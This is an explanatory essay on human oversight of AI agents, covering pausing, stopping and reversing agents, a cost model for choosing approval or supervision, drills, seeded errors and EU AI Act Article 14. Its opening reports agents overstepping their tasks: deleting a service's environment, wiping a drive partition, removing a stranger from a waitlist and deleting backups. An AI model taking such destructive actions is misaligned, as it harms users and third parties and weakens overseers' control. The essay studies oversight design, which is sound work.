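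Deleted data may take much longer to restore than it took to delete. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug but instead deleted the environment in which a service ran, to recreate it. The service was offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. In another case, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

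Some of an agent's failures affect people who have never used it. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it could not restore her place. Similarly, the sender of an e-mail to a customer can apologise or correct it but can't make the customer forget it. In such cases, repair includes notifying the people affected, because they may need to protect themselves or undo something that only they can undo.

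Actions like these seem to be uncommon. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and Claude labeled only 0.8% as irreversible, though it couldn't always tell whether an action was real or simulated. But an agent can take hundreds of actions in one task. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time. The real figure will differ because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks. Many irreversible actions are also what the user wanted.

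### Pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing

Researchers who study the control of AI agents use "interruptibility" in a broad sense, to mean an operator's ability to pause, redirect and stop an agent and to reverse what it has done. The agent must also be unable to disable these controls.

Each ability helps with a different part of the delay. A pause gives the supervisor time to understand the problem while the agent does no further harm, much as an approval gate does. It also disrupts the work less than a full stop if she is mistaken, because the agent can resume where it left off. Redirecting lets her correct a misunderstanding without losing the useful work. A full stop is better when she no longer trusts the agent or doesn't know what is wrong. Reversing the agent's actions deals with the damage that remains afterwards.

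Pausing an agent at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, and deletes each original after copying it. Pausing it halfway through leaves the records split between the two databases, and staff who check only one will find half their customers missing. The agent's designers need to decide beforehand where it can safely stop, as NEAR's engineers had to decide what the spacecraft should do after its engine shut down.

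Reversal needs even more preparation. A company can restore a deleted database only if it has a backup that the agent couldn't also delete. It can cancel an e-mail only if the system holds messages for a while before sending them (a veto window). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* concludes that reversibility depends on which operations the agent is allowed to carry out, and that designers can't add it to the interface afterwards.

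A reversal can also go wrong. If an agent makes a mistake at noon and staff notice it at five, restoring the noon backup would erase five hours of everyone else's work. If they reverse only the agent's changes, they need a reliable record of each one, and later work may already depend on some of them. The later staff notice the mistake, the harder it is to separate the damage from legitimate changes.

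The law mostly covers the stop itself. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence or data they must preserve, or when the system may start again.

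## How should a control mode be chosen for a task?

The owner of a machine should first check that the time to corrective action would be shorter than the time available. Suppose a pump fills a tank, which overflows 15 minutes after the level sensor fails. Under supervised operation, operators might usually stop the pump within five minutes but take longer than 15 in about one failure in 20, letting the tank overflow. The owner might accept that risk with water but not with acid.

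An approval gate before each filling wouldn't help, because the sensor can fail after the operator approves. A float switch that cuts the power would help, so the owner may decide to change the equipment rather than the control mode. A gate is more useful when a single action does the harm, such as deleting a database, because the machine waits for approval before acting. But waiting is dangerous if the threat comes from outside the machine, as in missile defence.

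Some machines do harm through many small actions, so there is no single moment when it becomes too late to correct a failure. The owner then has to decide how many wrong actions she can tolerate. If the machine acts every ten seconds and she can tolerate 30 wrong actions, she has five minutes to correct the failure.

Several modes may pass this test, and human control has drawbacks. Work stops while the machine waits for an answer, and a person watching a machine can't do much else. Sometimes the right action also comes too late, as when a system that detects a gas leak waits for permission to close the valve. Scharre tells militaries to weigh the risks of autonomous weapons against their usefulness and the disadvantages of keeping a human in the loop. For many civilian tasks, an owner can roughly estimate both sides of this comparison in numbers.

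### The 8-hour machine again

The machine from the earlier example acts every ten seconds and completes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour run. Each hour of delay and each hour of someone's attention counts as a loss of 1, and each wrong action as a loss of 100. A supervisor watches for all eight hours. A reviewer needs 20 seconds per action, which takes 16 hours of attention and makes the run 16 hours longer. The numbers of wrong actions come from the earlier calculation, which assumed a supervisor who reacts in two minutes and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors.

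| | Fully autonomous | Supervised | Semi-autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of attention | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Hours of delay | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong actions in a failed run | 1,440 | 12 | 0.11 |
| Average cost of a run | $144{,}000p$ | $8 + 1{,}200p$ | $32 + 11p$ |

Here $p$ is the chance that the machine fails during a run. If mode B costs more to operate than mode A but lets fewer wrong actions through, B is cheaper overall when

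$$p > \frac{C_B - C_A}{k\,(N_A - N_B)}$$

where $C$ is the cost of delay and attention per run, $N$ is the number of wrong actions in a failed run, and $k$ is the cost of each one. Supervision beats no oversight when $p$ is above about 0.006%, or one run in 18,000. Approval beats supervision when $p$ is above about 2%, or one run in 50. Supervision is the cheapest choice over the wide range in between.

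The thresholds move when the assumptions change.

| Change | Supervision beats no oversight above | Approval beats supervision above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0056% | 2.0% |
| Supervisor takes ten minutes to react | 0.0058% | 0.4% |
| Supervisor misses one failure in 100 completely | 0.0057% | 0.9% |
| Reviewer catches only 10% of errors | 0.0056% | 8% |
| A wrong action costs 1,000 | 0.00056% | 0.2% |
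| An hour of delay costs 10 | 0.0056% | 14% |

The supervisor's speed barely affects whether she is worth having, because even a slow supervisor prevents most of the 1,440 wrong actions. Her speed does strongly affect whether approval would be better. If each error costs more, both thresholds fall in proportion.

Requiring approval is harder to justify when acting too late causes harm. Suppose something urgent happens in one run in 100, and the 20-second wait for approval then causes damage worth 1,000. That adds an average of 10 in damage per approved run and raises the threshold for approval from 2.0% to 2.9%.

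The thresholds for approval assume that reviews are independent. In the extreme case described earlier, a reviewer who misses the first error also misses all the rest, and 144 wrong actions get through on average. Approval is then never better than supervision, however often the machine fails, because it costs more and lets more errors through.

A careless reviewer can also look like a better choice than a supervisor. If she clicks "yes" after two seconds on each action, she adds 1.6 hours of delay and uses 1.6 hours of attention, for a total of 3.2 hours compared with the supervisor's 8. If she catches 10% of errors and each miss is independent, she is the better choice at any failure rate. But if she has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the failure at once and otherwise never notices it, 1,296 wrong actions get through on average. Supervision is then better unless the machine fails in fewer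 than about one run in 27,000. An owner who counts the hours but doesn't measure what the reviewer catches will probably choose the wrong mode.

### How often will the machine fail?

The owner also needs an estimate of $p$, which is hard to get for a complex machine. Scharre, drawing on "normal accident" theory, argues that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable over a long enough time and that people often can't predict their rate. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code. Even at the lowest rate, its software would contain about 2,000 errors, most of them perhaps harmless.

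Test runs can put an upper limit on $p$. After about 150 independent runs without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 2%, the point at which supervision becomes cheaper than approval. At one run a day, that takes five months. To show with the same confidence that $p$ is below 0.0056%, where the machine doesn't need a supervisor, she would need about 53,000 runs without a failure, or 146 years. A hundred machines could finish in about 18 months, but if they share software and work in similar conditions, their runs are not really independent.

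So an owner can often gather enough evidence to replace approval with supervision, but rarely enough to remove the supervisor when errors are this serious. If the loss from a wrong action is 1 instead of 100, only about 530 clean runs are needed.

### Different modes for different actions

A machine can use different modes for different actions. One sensible arrangement is to require approval for irreversible actions, supervise reversible ones, and set fixed limits on actions too fast or too numerous for anyone to watch. For example, an agent that manages customer accounts might ask before deleting an account and edit records under supervision, with a log that lets staff undo each change. It might look up records by itself, up to 1,000 an hour.

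For the 8-hour machine, suppose one action in ten is irreversible and causes a loss of 910 if it is wrong, while each of the others causes a loss of 10, so the average is still 100. The supervisor watches the whole run and also approves the 288 irreversible actions, which adds 1.6 hours of delay and 1.6 hours of attention. A run without a failure then takes 11.2 hours of delay and attention combined, compared with 8 under supervision alone and 32 with approval for every action.

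If the machine fails, about 11 reversible errors get through in the two minutes before she reacts, but she catches 90% of the irreversible ones. The damage comes to about 217, compared with 1,200 under supervision alone. This assumes that rejecting a bad action doesn't alert her to the failure any sooner, which is pessimistic. The mixed arrangement gives most of the protection of full approval with a fraction of the delay, and it has the lowest expected loss of the three if the machine fails in between about 0.3% and 10% of runs.

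In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose a mixed arrangement for companies that run many AI agents. Instead of each having its own approval rules, the agents would send their requests to one shared component. This component would determine when to involve a person, whom to involve, how to reach them, and whether they approve, correct or only monitor. An agent would ask when an action could have a large financial or operational effect, when the case is unfamiliar, when regulations require it, or when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold.

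The confidence trigger seems the weakest of these, because a system can be confident and wrong, like the neural networks that confidently classified static as animals. A trigger based on the action, such as "any payment over $500", still works when the agent has misunderstood the task.

Cheng and Cheng also point out that the communication channel affects response time, and suggest text or chat messages for urgent requests and e-mail for the rest. A slow channel is most harmful for warnings about a supervised machine, because the machine keeps acting until someone responds.

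One person may have to approve some actions and supervise others, which Baum and Laux treat as a design problem. This double role causes little trouble with a single machine that pauses during each review. But if the same person also supervises three other machines, nobody is watching them while she reads a request from the first.

### Someone has to sort the actions first

The main weakness of a mixed arrangement is that someone must classify the actions correctly beforehand. Suppose the designer of the 8-hour machine mistakes one irreversible action in ten for a reversible one, so those actions skip the gate. Mislabelling then lets through about as many irreversible errors as the reviewer misses. Training her better would not help with the mislabelled ones, because she never reviews them.

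Many actions also can't be permanently labeled reversible or irreversible. Staff can undo the deletion of a file if they have a backup, but the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database. A customer can recover a payment only until the bank has settled it. A label such as "reversible for one hour" would be more accurate and would allow a comparison with the time to corrective action. If the supervisor often needs two hours to notice a wrong payment that can be reversed for only one, payments should require approval first.

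Actions that are easy to undo individually can also cause harm in combination. Changing a customer's e-mail address and sending a password reset are each easy to undo, but doing both can give a stranger access to the account, and the stranger may empty it before anyone reverses either step.

A cautious designer can require approval for every action that isn't on a list of harmless ones. This covers actions nobody anticipated, but it produces more requests, and people who answer many requests tend to read them less carefully. Having a separate program label actions as harmless or not is also safer, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may misjudge what its own actions will do.

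### Drills and seeded errors

The thresholds depend on how quickly a supervisor reacts and how many errors a reviewer catches. People are usually more alert when they know they are being tested, so both are best measured without warning.

In an unannounced drill, a tester makes a supervised machine appear to fail at a random time, including at night and during shift changes. The tester should measure the time from the start of the staged failure until the correction takes effect, because operators can respond quickly at first and still fail to correct the problem. Scharre describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disengaged after the airspeed sensors froze. The pilots identified the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, but then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it. All 228 people on board died.

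The slowest responses matter most, and it takes many drills to find them. If the staff correct 59 drills in a row within ten minutes, the owner can be 95% confident that they would correct at least 95% of similar failures in that time. Twenty drills would not be enough, because there is a 36% chance that all 20 go well even if one response in 20 is too slow. A drill that nobody notices has to count as a miss, because leaving it out would improve the average when supervision is at its worst.

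A drill must not create the danger it tests for, so the tester can send false readings to the supervisor's display and divert her commands to a simulator while someone else watches the real machine. Frequent drills may lead staff to mistake a real failure for another drill, so the tester should never confirm that a failure was a drill until staff have responded to it.

For an approval gate, the equivalent is a seeded error, a wrong action that the tester adds to the reviewer's queue and that can't take effect even if approved. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in coding sessions worked this way. A reviewer who catches 90 out of 100 seeded errors probably has a true catch rate between about 83% and 94%. Some seeded errors should be repeated several times in a row to show whether a reviewer who misses one once keeps missing it.

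Seeding also makes errors more common. If one real action in 1,000 is wrong and the tester seeds one in 50, the reviewer sees errors about 20 times as often as usual. She may become more careful, which is good for safety but means the test overestimates how well she would do without the seeds. An owner who wants to rely on the measured catch rate should keep seeding permanently.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, warn that simulated people often fail to reflect how much real people vary, which is a reason not to let a language model play the reviewer, even though it would be cheaper. They also criticize tests of human-agent systems for rarely measuring how much time people spend giving feedback. Drills and seeded errors can record this time too, so the owner learns how much attention review takes as well as how much it helps.

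Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the agent can safely take those actions without asking. But people also approve repeatedly when they have stopped reading, so this rule could remove the approval gate where reviewers have become careless. Seeded errors would also help here, because if the same reviewers catch most of them, their approvals are much better evidence that the actions are safe.

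### Is human approval a bottleneck?

A machine that waits for people can't work faster than they answer. Cheng and Cheng say that human intervention can't be continuous because it would cancel the efficiency gains of automation. The problem gets worse when one reviewer serves many agents. A reviewer who averages 20 seconds per request can handle 180 an hour. If 90 requests arrive each hour, and both arrival and review times vary randomly, each request takes about 40 seconds on average, including the wait. At the same review speed, 171 requests an hour raise that average to almost seven minutes.

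Zou and colleagues argue for keeping people involved. They think it is too early to deploy fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings, because language models invent facts and misread vague instructions. A person can correct the invented facts and clarify the instructions. They would judge progress by how well an agent works with people rather than by how independent it is.

A short wait can save time if it makes success more likely. Suppose an agent takes $t$ minutes per attempt, succeeds with probability $s$, and starts again after each failure. If a question to the user raises the chance of success to $s'$, waiting $w$ minutes for the answer saves time on average when

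$$w < t\left(\frac{s'}{s} - 1\right)$$

An agent that takes 30 minutes per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time averages 50 minutes per success. If asking a question raises its success rate to 80%, it can wait up to ten minutes for the answer without increasing that average. An agent that is ten times faster, with the same success rates, can wait only one minute, which supports the complaint about bottlenecks.

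But this counts a failure only as lost time for the agent. If someone also has to spend an hour cleaning up after each failed attempt, the faster agent can wait up to 21 minutes. The total time for the agent's work and the repair of its mistakes is what matters, and a faster agent's mistakes aren't necessarily quicker to repair.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Cheng and Cheng also want people to decide the high-risk cases. The remaining question, how much a human answer raises the success rate, is empirical. Zou and colleagues point to uses in medicine, finance and software, but the review of more than a hundred studies mentioned earlier suggests that adding a person doesn't always help. The case for waiting for an answer is strongest when the person knows something the agent can't find out, such as which of two customers called Smith the user meant. It is weakest for a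 routine command that the reviewer doesn't understand well enough to reject.

### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, the law will also affect the choice of control mode for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight as they stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

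As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

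For most systems, the article doesn't prescribe a control mode. Semi-autonomous or supervised operation could satisfy it, depending on how well people can use their powers. Fully autonomous operation is harder to reconcile with effective oversight during use, although the words "appropriate and proportionate" might allow it for a function like emergency braking, which nobody could correct in time.

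The exception is remote biometric identification, or recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement is an approval gate, so a veto window would not be enough. Two people who look at the same pair of photographs may still make the same mistake. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

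Article 14 sets no time limit for a person to notice a malfunction or for the system to halt. Oversight that always comes after the harm is arguably not "effective", but the people who design and use the system decide how many seconds or hours to allow. By contrast, the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping can give drivers ten seconds because it covers one kind of machine doing one task. Article 14 also contains no mention of drills or seeded errors.

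The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III of the Act) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

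A system already on the market by its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, if it is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The European Union also removed machinery, such as factory robots, from the products the Act covers directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

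A European standard on human oversight is in preparation. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the draft to 7 August 2026 and gives 7 October as the deadline for public comment. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as terms, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector and are mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. A single time limit would probably not suit every system the standard covers, but it could require each provider to measure the time to corrective action and compare it with the time available.
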